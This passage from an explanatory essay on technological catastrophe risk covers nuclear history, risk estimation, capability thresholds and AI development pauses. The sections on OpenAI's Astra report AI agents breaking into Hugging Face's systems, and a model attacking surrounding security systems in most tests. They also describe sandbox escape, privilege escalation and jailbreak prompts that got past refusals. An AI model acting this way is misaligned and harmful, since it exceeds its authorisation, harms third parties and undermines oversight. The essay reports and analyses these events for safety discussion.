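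The reaction could spread only if fusing nuclei released energy faster than the hot air lost it. The physicists focused on nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. Where they did not know how readily its nuclei would react, they assumed a dangerously high rate. Even so, in their calculations the air always lost more energy as radiation than it gained from fusion. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the physicist Hans Bethe had never believed in the danger, because he found unjustified assumptions in Teller's first calculations.

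The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, did not ignite the atmosphere. Teller and two colleagues wrote up the argument against ignition a year later, but still recommended further work because the reasoning was complex and rested on few experiments.

On 1 March 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They had predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but it produced 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the usual explanation is that the designers assumed only lithium-6 would add to the explosion, but lithium-7 contributed even more energy. However, the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) states that the exact reason for the miscalculation was still classified. Bostrom considers it lucky that the scientists made their mistake about Castle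 Bravo and not about Trinity.

The scientists were better prepared than this story suggests. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history for the US government, reports that the designers had also calculated a maximum yield, at the request of the test's scientific staff, and sent it to the test's leaders 11 days beforehand. The actual yield of 15 megatons exceeded the best estimate but not this maximum. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had already insisted on keeping aircraft far enough away for an even larger explosion, which may have saved lives.

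The planners had required the expected danger zone to contain no inhabited islands, but they misjudged where the fallout would land, and it overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that fallout would have reached inhabited atolls even at the predicted yield, since a 7-megaton test in the same series produced a cloud of similar size. If so, calculating the yield correctly would not have protected the islanders.

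### When the calculation is less reliable than its answer

If scientists calculate that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance of happening, their figure assumes that their argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include the possibility that it is not:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

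Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The second part of the formula then adds one in a million to the total risk, however small the calculated risk is.

| Risk calculated by the scientists | Risk after allowing for a flawed argument |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500,000 |
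| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | about 1 in a million |

The bottom row is realistic. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 1 in 10⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a disaster. Once the calculated risk is that small, making it smaller achieves nothing unless the argument also becomes more reliable.

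A flaw rate of one in a thousand may be too optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Longer arguments are also more likely to contain a mistake. One safety analysis of an earlier American collider needed about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed.

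A risk estimate can go wrong in three places. The calculation may be wrong, as when engineers lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The model may leave out something that matters, as when the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb assumed that lithium-7 would not add to the explosion. Or the underlying theory may be incomplete. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin estimated from Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody yet knew that radioactive decay also produces heat.

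If a calculation that puts a risk close to zero is flawed, the true risk could be much higher than calculated but only slightly lower. Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. They reply that nobody knows of any way a falling pencil could destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to be fatal, and the two possibilities cancel out.

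The hardest number to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, in a world of 6.5 billion people. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent to stay within that limit. Ord and colleagues thought it overly bold to assume such a low figure without further argument.

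Independent arguments can make an estimate much more reliable. In 2008 Mangano and Steven Giddings argued that any black holes from the collider should evaporate at once. Any that did not evaporate should keep their electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. Even if both arguments failed, any black hole able to consume Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense old stars that astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. Adding more arguments helps far less if they share a mistaken assumption.

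This kind of calculation works best for accidents whose physics is well understood. Physicists could calculate how nitrogen nuclei behave, but no comparable theory predicts how many people would use an engineered pathogen or whether two frightened governments would go to war. People often turn to the historical record for these dangers.

### What survival can tell us

Cosmic rays strike Earth and the Moon with more energy than any collider can produce. Since both are still here, physicists argued that colliders must be safe. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in this argument. Even if such collisions usually destroyed planets, anyone alive to consider the question would be on a planet that had been lucky so far, and would see the same record of survival. By then an American collider had been running for five years, judged safe on the basis of the incomplete argument. Tegmark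 and Bostrom corrected the argument and estimated the risk from colliders at less than one in a trillion per year.

Our survival alone is weak evidence about dangers that leave no survivors. An observation is more informative if we could have survived to see the opposite outcome. For example, we would still be here if black holes had destroyed distant stars, so the survival of those stars is more informative than our own.

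How much this problem affects the nuclear record depends on how many people a war would kill. Suppose the yearly chance of nuclear war is either 0.1 or 2 per cent, and we initially think both equally likely. The chance of avoiding war for 80 years is 92 per cent at the lower risk and 20 per cent at the higher. Now imagine many worlds of each kind, and ask what share of the people alive after 80 years would live in a world that had avoided nuclear war.

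| Share of people a war would kill | Share seeing no war, lower risk | Share seeing no war, higher risk | Probability of the lower risk after seeing no war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 93% | 23% | 80% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 96% | 51% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Eighty years of peace are therefore good evidence against frequent wars that would kill 15 per cent of humanity, which is Bostrom's minimum for devastation. They provide almost no evidence about wars that would kill everyone. This calculation does not use the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to worlds with more survivors. For anyone who accepts that assumption, a long peace is again evidence of safety, even from extinction.

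Near misses give survivors something else to study. The yearly risk of accidental war is roughly

near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a war

The historical record helps in estimating the first number. Bostrom notes that since the Cold War ended, opened archives and the testimony of retired officials have revealed many incidents that seem to have brought the world close to disaster. The number of incidents discovered also depends on which files historians are allowed to read, so a rise in that number does not show that the danger was growing.

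The chance that a near miss would have become a war is harder to estimate than the number of near misses. Suppose there were ten serious near misses in 80 years. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of becoming a war, the chance of getting through all ten was 90 per cent. If each had a 1 in 5 chance, it was 11 per cent. Historians who agree on the facts of every incident can still disagree about whether humanity was lucky if they differ on how reliable they think the remaining safeguards were. An incident stopped by one officer's refusal is more alarming than one stopped by several independent checks.

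Survivorship bias can also distort the count of near misses. If nine out of ten near misses ended in extinction, survivors would on average find only a tenth as many on record as such a dangerous world normally produces. A short list of near misses is therefore only partly reassuring, and it can't include any from technologies that nobody has built.

### A map of technologies that do not exist yet

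Ćirković rejects Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls blindly from an urn, and wants to identify dangerous inventions before anyone makes them. Because technologies build on one another, researchers could draw something like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, which shows what a player must develop before each new invention. They could then search the tree for dangers and decide which lines of research to restrict.

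He compares the task to repairing a car. A modern car has tens of thousands of parts, but a good mechanic can find a fault without knowing every part, because they understand what the main groups of parts do and which ones tend to fail. Likewise, a map of technology could be useful without describing every possible machine.

Some of the methods needed to recognise a dangerous threshold in advance already exist. In exploratory engineering, researchers ask which devices would be possible under known physics, even if nobody can build them yet. Other researchers analyse patents or combine the judgements of many experts. Ćirković suggests methods that score technologies on several conflicting criteria and allow for imprecise answers, and he expects AI to help with the computing.

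The clearest objection to mapping dangerous thresholds in advance is that the task is too complex. If nobody has foreseen a technology, its links to existing knowledge are probably indirect. Some of the worst dangers may also depend on how societies respond, as with tools that distort public debate. Ćirković replies that experts have often declared things impossible shortly before someone achieved them. The philosopher Auguste Comte, for example, thought we would never learn what distant stars are made of. Ćirković puts the burden of proof on anyone who says such mapping is impossible.

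These examples show that confident pessimism can be wrong, but they are also a warning to anyone who would draw the map. Rutherford was still dismissing atomic energy nearly two decades after H. G. Wells described nuclear war in a 1914 novel. Even a map from 1914 that included atomic bombs could not have shown whether they would be as hard to build as real ones or as easy as the ones in Bostrom's thought experiment. How hard such a weapon is to build determines whether it crosses a devastation threshold.

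Even an accurate map would produce many false alarms if lethal technologies are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 possible technologies are lethal, and that the map identifies 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged as dangerous | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal technologies | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless technologies | about 500 | about 9,490 |

About 98 per cent of the flagged technologies would be harmless, so banning them all would mean giving up a great deal. The one lethal technology that the map missed could still cause a catastrophe. The map would be more useful for deciding what to study closely than what to ban.

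A map of dangers could also guide people who want to cause them, which is a further problem that Ćirković does not discuss. The better it showed what a weapon required, the more it would help someone build one. Szilard faced the same dilemma on a smaller scale in the easy nukes story.

Keeping a map of dangerous thresholds secret would make its mistakes harder to find. Outsiders could not check the written argument that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere until the government declassified it in 1973. The best policy probably depends on the kind of danger. If an experiment might destroy the world by accident, publishing the warning helps everyone avoid an outcome nobody wants. If a few malicious people could use the information to make a pathogen, sharing it only with a small group of trusted reviewers is safer, even though they will miss some errors.

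### Measuring what a system can do

AI developers set capability thresholds and test each new model against them. This avoids having to predict the whole future of a technology, but they can test only models that already exist.

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, does this under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the definition of its Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

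- It can find previously unknown flaws of all levels of severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model that it treated as reaching its High level, which is below Critical. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model, Astra. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the definition of Critical. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later and confirmed the designation in its *Safety overview* (2026).

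OpenAI began by giving Astra standard tests. It scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws during training, the company built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While taking it, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected web browser and ran commands on the computer running the browser. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

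The safeguards must address two dangers. Malicious people might use the model for attacks, so OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added automatic filters and limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities. The model might also do something unauthorised on its own, so another system monitors its reasoning and actions and can stop it. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened these protections.

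The second danger arises before release, because testing for a dangerous ability can itself be dangerous. During an earlier test of cyber abilities, which did not involve Astra, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

### Where measurement falls short

Once a model gets everything right on a test, the test can't measure how much more the model can do. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, and the next model could be ten times as capable and get the same score. Developers then need harder tests, which take time to write and check. Tests also change after release. OpenAI (2026) noted in Astra's system card, which describes its testing, that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations by 22 September and added new results.

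A model can also do well in tests and still fail in rare cases. OpenAI used tasks like those in the Hugging Face incident to test whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. But a model that behaves well in all of 100 tests could still misbehave in up to about 3 per cent of similar cases, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If it faced a million such cases in use, it could make as many as 30,000 attempts, which other safeguards would have to stop.

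In another set of tests, OpenAI used prompts designed to get around the model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of these requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI's filters and account monitoring may catch a persistent attacker, so we cannot infer from a single refusal rate how often determined attackers would succeed.

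A threshold can also be recognised too late. Astra acquired its abilities during training, and OpenAI could establish that they met the Critical definition only after it had built the model, though before release. A warning level has to be low enough to leave time for a response. If an ability doubles every six months and the necessary safeguards take a year to build, work on them has to start when the ability is at a quarter of the dangerous level.

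Developers also have to judge what counts as "many" systems or a "hardened" target. OpenAI wrote the definition, ran the tests and decided that the safeguards were sufficient for release, and it earns money from releasing models. This is not evidence that it judged Astra dishonestly, since it used outside testers as well as its own and reached a conclusion that delayed its own product. But outsiders have less reason to trust a favourable judgement from a company that benefits from it. A company can also rewrite a voluntary policy when keeping it becomes expensive, so a threshold announced today may no longer apply when a model reaches it.

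### What crossing a capability threshold means

People can use a capability threshold to decide when to act, but crossing one does not show that a technology has begun to do more harm than good. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level but was safe enough to release with safeguards. The two conclusions are consistent, whether or not the second was correct.

The same ability can help attackers and defenders, so its effect depends on who can use it first. Suppose a widely used program has 1,000 serious flaws, and attackers could find 100 of them without AI. Suppose also that only the program's makers have a model that finds all 1,000. If they repair 900, including 90 of the 100 that attackers could find, attackers can find only 10. If everyone gets the model before the repairs, attackers can find all 1,000. The model would get the same score on a capability test in both cases.

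A technology can also do more harm than good without reaching any capability threshold. A model that could not break into a well-protected system might still make ordinary fraud much cheaper. If the losses from fraud exceeded the model's benefits, a test for advanced cyberattacks would not detect the problem.

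## Would stopping or slowing development reduce the danger?

If people can't be sure of recognising a dangerous technology in time, one response is to stop or slow development. They could halt all technological development, relinquish a single technology, pause work temporarily, or continue at a slower pace. If a dangerous technology is ten years away, it would arrive in twelve years with a two-year pause and in twenty at half the present pace, while a successful ban would prevent it.

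An objection to one of these proposals may not apply to the others. For example, even if humanity cannot stop inventing things, a company can wait six weeks before training its next AI model.

### Stopping everything

Bostrom rejects a general halt for two reasons. He defines technology so broadly that a halt would require nearly everyone in the world to stop inventing, which he considers hardly realistic. He would also count a permanent halt as an existential catastrophe, which he calls permanent stagnation. People would survive but lose everything that further development could have brought.

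The second reason depends on how much we value what humanity might become. For people alive today, a world that stayed at its present level of development would be far better than extinction, and their descendants could live good lives for centuries. But they would still face existing dangers, and catastrophe would eventually be certain unless their institutions kept making the world safer.

An older argument against halting is that the chance to advance may not return. In the early fifteenth century, China's ocean-going ships were arguably better than any in Europe, and Admiral Zheng He's fleets reached East Africa. By the sixteenth century the fleets were gone, for political reasons that historians still debate. Europe's rival states kept exploring because no Chinese ruler controlled them. If the whole world halted, no outsiders would be left to continue. People who tried to restart much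 later might also find the most accessible fuel and ores already used up.

This example shows that a country can lose its lead without a war or a plague. It is weaker evidence that a civilisation can permanently lose the ability to advance, since China now builds space stations. The argument is strongest against a halt enforced by a world government, which could keep it in place long after the reason for it had gone, and has little force against a pause of a few months in one industry.

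### Giving up one technology

In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in Wired (2000), the computer scientist and Sun Microsystems co-founder Bill Joy proposed that humanity give up only the most dangerous work in genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, which aims to build things from individual atoms and molecules. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ or a self-copying machine can multiply after its release. Companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and the knowledge behind them is easy to copy, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, using materials that are hard to obtain.

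Joy considered the alternatives worse. Moving into space would leave most people behind, and those who left might still face the danger. Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, had suggested protecting the planet with a kind of immune system made of tiny machines, but Joy feared that it might attack living things by mistake. He also doubted that anyone could build such defences in time.

Joy admitted that it would be difficult to check whether people had given up a technology. The more closely forbidden work resembles permitted work, the more inspectors need to see, which leaves individuals with less privacy and companies with fewer trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of ethics and to report violations even if they would suffer greatly for it.

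The inventor Ray Kurzweil shared many of Joy's fears but thought Joy wanted to give up too much. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, argued that nanotechnology results from a trend towards smaller parts throughout industry, so there is no single project to shut down. He also argued that a broad ban would deprive sick people of future treatments and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would continue it. He supported "fine-grained" relinquishment instead, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

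The philosopher Max More rejected giving up dangerous technologies in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (Extropy Institute, 2000). He thought that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical and military benefits, and that if only responsible people did so, they would disarm themselves while others stayed armed. He also argued that giving up these technologies might be wrong even if it improved humanity's chances of survival, because he valued knowledge and progress above survival. This last argument is unconvincing when the danger is extinction, which would also end the search for knowledge.

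Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that anyone could choose the right technologies to give up. In a reply excerpted in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he pointed out that we can't even agree on whether cars have been good for society. But we can reject one part of nuclear physics without judging the whole field. Bostrom gives the example of using lasers to enrich uranium. If this made enrichment cheaper and possible in a smaller plant, nuclear weapons would be easier to build, and he doubts that slightly cheaper electricity would be worth that risk.

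Another common objection is that secrets spread. In Bostrom's story about easily made nuclear bombs, the secret gets out whatever Szilard does. The real Szilard had more success. In 1940 he persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements showing that very pure graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists misjudged graphite and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949, but the secrecy may have helped hold back the German project during the war.

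### Three attempts at restraint

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared they might accidentally create a new disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would introduce DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. No inspectors checked, but as far as anyone knows, scientists everywhere complied. The field was small, and several of the letter's signers were leading it.

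The letter also called for a meeting to decide what to do next. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk, such as secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They still ruled out a few of the most dangerous experiments. The pause had lasted about seven months. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued rules for the research it funded, and it later relaxed them as the feared harms did not appear.

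Asilomar shows that scientists can pause long enough to agree on precautions. But the biotechnology industry hardly existed then, and nobody was asking scientists to stop for good, so Asilomar doesn't show that they would give up a profitable technology.

Joy's model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which President Nixon renounced in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. Joy explains in Wired that the government had realised such weapons take enormous effort to create but are then easy for others to copy. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members, including the Soviet Union, promised not to develop, produce or stockpile these weapons, but could still work with germs for peaceful or protective purposes.

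The treaty provided no inspectors. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Around the time the treaty came into force, the Soviet government was expanding its weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 revealed much of the programme to Britain, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

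Eight years after Yeltsin's admission, Joy called the American decision to give up biological weapons a "shining example". That is too generous to the treaty that followed, which failed to stop a powerful state that wanted the weapons and could hide its work on them. The United States kept its promise partly because it had nuclear weapons and did not need biological ones. The treaty did make it harder for governments to defend such weapons openly, and it remains in force after more than 50 years.

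The most recent case concerns a hypothetical organism called a mirror bacterium. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise molecules largely by their shape, so they might fail to detect it, and viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. If it found enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

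In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this danger in the journal *Science*, including some who had been working towards mirror cells. They asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to support the work, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. They did not object to research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines. The appeal is voluntary and has no end date. Nobody was close to making a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade, so the appeal has not yet been tested on anyone able to make one.

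The appeal's timing still helps, because scientists made it before any company depended on mirror bacteria and while creating them would still require many difficult steps. The Asilomar conference also came early. By contrast, the United States already had the bomb and the Soviet Union wanted one when the United Nations considered a plan in 1946 to put nuclear weapons work under an international agency, and governments never adopted it.

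These cases suggest that restraint works best when the forbidden work is narrow, few people can do it, and they can get most of what they want in other ways. Inspection is necessary when someone has a strong reason to cheat. Artificial intelligence meets few of these conditions, because many companies and countries want it and the same training can produce both the benefits and the danger. Its developers still began pausing some of their work in 2026.

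### The AI slowdown of 2026

In August 2026, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra*, it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It paused training again in September and, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

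On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of the rival AI company Anthropic, called for a wider slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face incident had shown how a large group of agents could act together against targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet. He also links to an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

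Amodei saw little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models at the time could not deceive people or carry out attacks in any significant way. He compares studying them for such dangers to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He believes that researchers can learn much more from current models, and that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

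He proposed three steps. Each company would give independent evaluators access similar to its employees' access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

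The US government did not follow them. President Trump dismissed calls for regulation and Republicans in Congress did little, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. That could change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses, although the White House may resist.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It said the reason was the need for better security and alignment, not any particular incident. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from improving the models to making them safer and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller experiments continued and would make up for part of the delay. Anthropic also began testing a 14-day wait after training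 a leading model, during which it uses the model for safety work but not to make later models more capable.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but asked for laws to slow it down. One proposal would extend the wait to between 60 and 90 days for every leading company. Another would let the authorities block a model that reaches a certain level of ability without meeting that level's safety standard.

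A few hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed a movable limit on how much more intelligent than humans an AI system may become. A company would have to show that it could control the risks at one level before moving to the next. UA.News notes that they did not explain what role the government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Both companies kept releasing new models during these months, as the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports. Anthropic released two in November. Some critics consider a slowdown far too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei wants developers to build AI more slowly, not to give up any kind of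 it permanently.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz questions Amodei's assumption that careful work can make the risk very small. If it can't, slowing down only delays the danger a little.

### What a pause has to achieve

A pause lowers the total risk only if it makes later development safer by more than the risk that accumulates in the meantime:

yearly hazard rate during the pause × length of the pause < fall in the risk from later development

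Suppose that developing a new technology carries a cumulative risk of 0.1, and that the present state of the world adds 0.002 a year. A two-year pause adds 0.004, so it is worthwhile if people use the time to bring the later risk below 0.096. If they halve the later risk to 0.05, the chance of survival rises from 90 to about 95 per cent. If they don't reduce it at all, the pause slightly lowers the chance of survival.

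The test is harder to pass if existing AI systems are already dangerous, because pausing the training of new models does not remove the danger from old ones. If the systems now in use added 0.02 to the risk each year, they would add 0.04 during a two-year pause, and safety work would have to bring the later risk below 0.06.

A pause that only postpones a disaster does not improve humanity's long-term chance of survival. Bostrom observes, however, that many people would prefer an unavoidable catastrophe to come after they and their families have died.

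The amount of safety work matters more than the length of the delay. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers and expects to reach a dangerous level of ability in 50 weeks.

| Policy | Safety work before the dangerous level (person-weeks) |
|---|---|
| No change | 5,000 |
| Six-week delay | 5,600 |
| Twice as many researchers, no delay | 10,000 |
| Twice as many researchers and a six-week delay | 11,200 |

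If the company recovered four of the six weeks by running smaller experiments, the delay alone would add only 200 person-weeks. By this measure, moving staff to safety work could do far more than a short postponement. The calculation assumes that new researchers are as useful as experienced ones and that more people can always get more done. But some safety work, such as watching how a new model behaves over several months, takes time however many people do it.

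It also helps to decide in advance what would justify resuming. The scientists who paused in 1974 had a meeting to prepare for and precautions to agree on. If developers only wait until a certain date, they may face the same dangers when they resume. Anthropic set a date, but it also promised to wait longer if its safety measures were not good enough by January. Since Anthropic makes that judgement itself, outsiders have to trust it or rely on independent evaluators.

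### When only some developers stop

A company that pauses alone can delay a dangerous technology by at most the length of its lead. Suppose that companies A, B and C would reach a dangerous level in 12, 15 and 20 months, and that each company that pauses does so for 12 months. If A paused alone, the delay would be only three months, because B would reach that level in month 15, whereas a pause by all three would delay it by 12 months.

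| Companies that pause | First to reach the dangerous level | Months from now | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 12 | none |
| A | B | 15 | 3 months |
| A and B | C | 20 | 8 months |
| All three | A | 24 | 12 months |

If A pauses alone, it gives up a year and the world gains three months. The pause could make things worse if A is the most careful company. If A's system would carry a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe and B's a 10 per cent risk, A's pause would double the risk, and people would have to halve the risk from B's system during the three months to cancel the increase. The three-month gain would also shrink if A's customers and engineers moved to B and helped it work faster.

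A lone pause can still help when each developer adds its own risk of an accident. If five companies each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe during a year of training, the total risk is about 5 per cent. If one of them stops for that year and the others carry on as before, it falls to about 4 per cent. Bostrom similarly argues that when a technology has a hidden danger, caution by the first developer helps only if less cautious ones don't rush in behind it, or if the world has become safer by the time they do.

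Amodei hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's precautions, especially when job applicants say they chose Anthropic because of those precautions. He accepts that this works best for the leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety. The quick support in September for a slower pace is some evidence for Amodei's view, although a company gives up much less by agreeing with an essay than by delaying a product.

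Companies could avoid the problem by slowing down together, but US competition law may treat that as illegal collusion. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. A law that applied to every company would remove this obstacle and make it harder for one of them to gain by breaking its promise, but businesses that benefit from rapid development would oppose it. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, doesn't think the industry needs to slow down, and his company would probably sell fewer chips if it did.

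An American law would not stop developers in other countries. If Chinese companies were nine months behind, the law could delay the first dangerous system by at most nine months unless China also slowed down. Amodei therefore wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced technology. The restrictions could lengthen the American lead and so allow a longer pause, but they could also make China less willing to join one.

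## What could make continued development safer?

A pause eventually ends, and a ban covers only the technologies people have agreed to give up. Other development continues, and its danger depends on the protection people have when a new technology arrives. They can try to invent that protection first, stop attackers before they act, settle disputes between states, or reduce the number of people who want mass destruction. They can also help some people survive if these measures fail.

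None of these responses works equally well against all four of Bostrom's types of vulnerability.

| Response | Small groups can cause mass destruction (Type 1) | States have reason to strike first (Type 2a) | Many small harms add up (Type 2b) | A technology hides a lethal accident (Type 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective technology first | Often helps | Can help or hurt | Helps if the harmless option becomes cheaper | Helps little |
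| Preventive policing | Main remedy if protection fails | May hurt | Sometimes helps | Helps little |
| Global governance | Needed if a state refuses to police | Main remedy | Main remedy | Helps if states agree to wait |
| Fewer people who want destruction | Buys time | Helps if leaders change | Helps little | No effect |
| Refuges and settlements | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Depends how far the accident spreads |

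### Protection before danger

In 2002, Bostrom set out the principle of **differential technological development**, which says that people should slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the risks from nature or from other technologies. Even if humanity will eventually invent everything it can, the order matters. For example, a vaccine against an engineered virus can prevent a pandemic if it arrives before the virus, but not if it arrives five years later.

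If the protection can't come before the danger, a shorter gap between them still helps. In the earlier pathogen example, the chance of devastation was 92 per cent with a five-year gap and 39 per cent with a one-year gap. People could shorten the gap from five years to one by delaying the pathogen by two years and bringing the protection forward by two.

The principle can also help with Type 2b. Suppose a harmful process saves each user 3 per cent of their income. Even if people became twice as altruistic, so that they would give up a saving of 2 per cent instead of 1, most would still use it. A harmless process that cost less would remove the temptation without making anyone more altruistic.

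### Defensive acceleration

The best-known recent version of this idea comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. He wants to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, including protection against physical attacks, diseases, hacking and misinformation, without giving more power to central authorities. He set out the idea in a late 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He reviewed it a year later in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025).

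Buterin thinks defence and freedom support each other, because small communities can look after themselves when defence is easy. When attack is easy, people either live in constant danger or submit to a strong protector, who may never give up power.

He imagines a new pandemic in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air, and pocket devices detect the virus from a single breath. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the device finds the virus nearby and stay at home if they test positive. This is enough to end the outbreak within two months.

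A hypothetical example shows how such measures could work together. Suppose that each infected person would normally infect three others, and that air filters halve this to 1.5. If 60 per cent of people follow the advice, and this prevents three quarters of the infections they would have caused, the number falls to 1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.75), or about 0.83. The outbreak then shrinks, because each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Without the filters, the number would be 1.65 and the outbreak would keep growing.

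Defences mainly cost money, and the people who pay for them often receive only a small part of the benefit. A restaurant that filters its air also protects everyone its customers meet later. Buterin therefore wants better ways to fund projects that benefit everyone but make little profit. Some investors have also become interested, and according to 80,000 Hours, the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme inspired by his essay.

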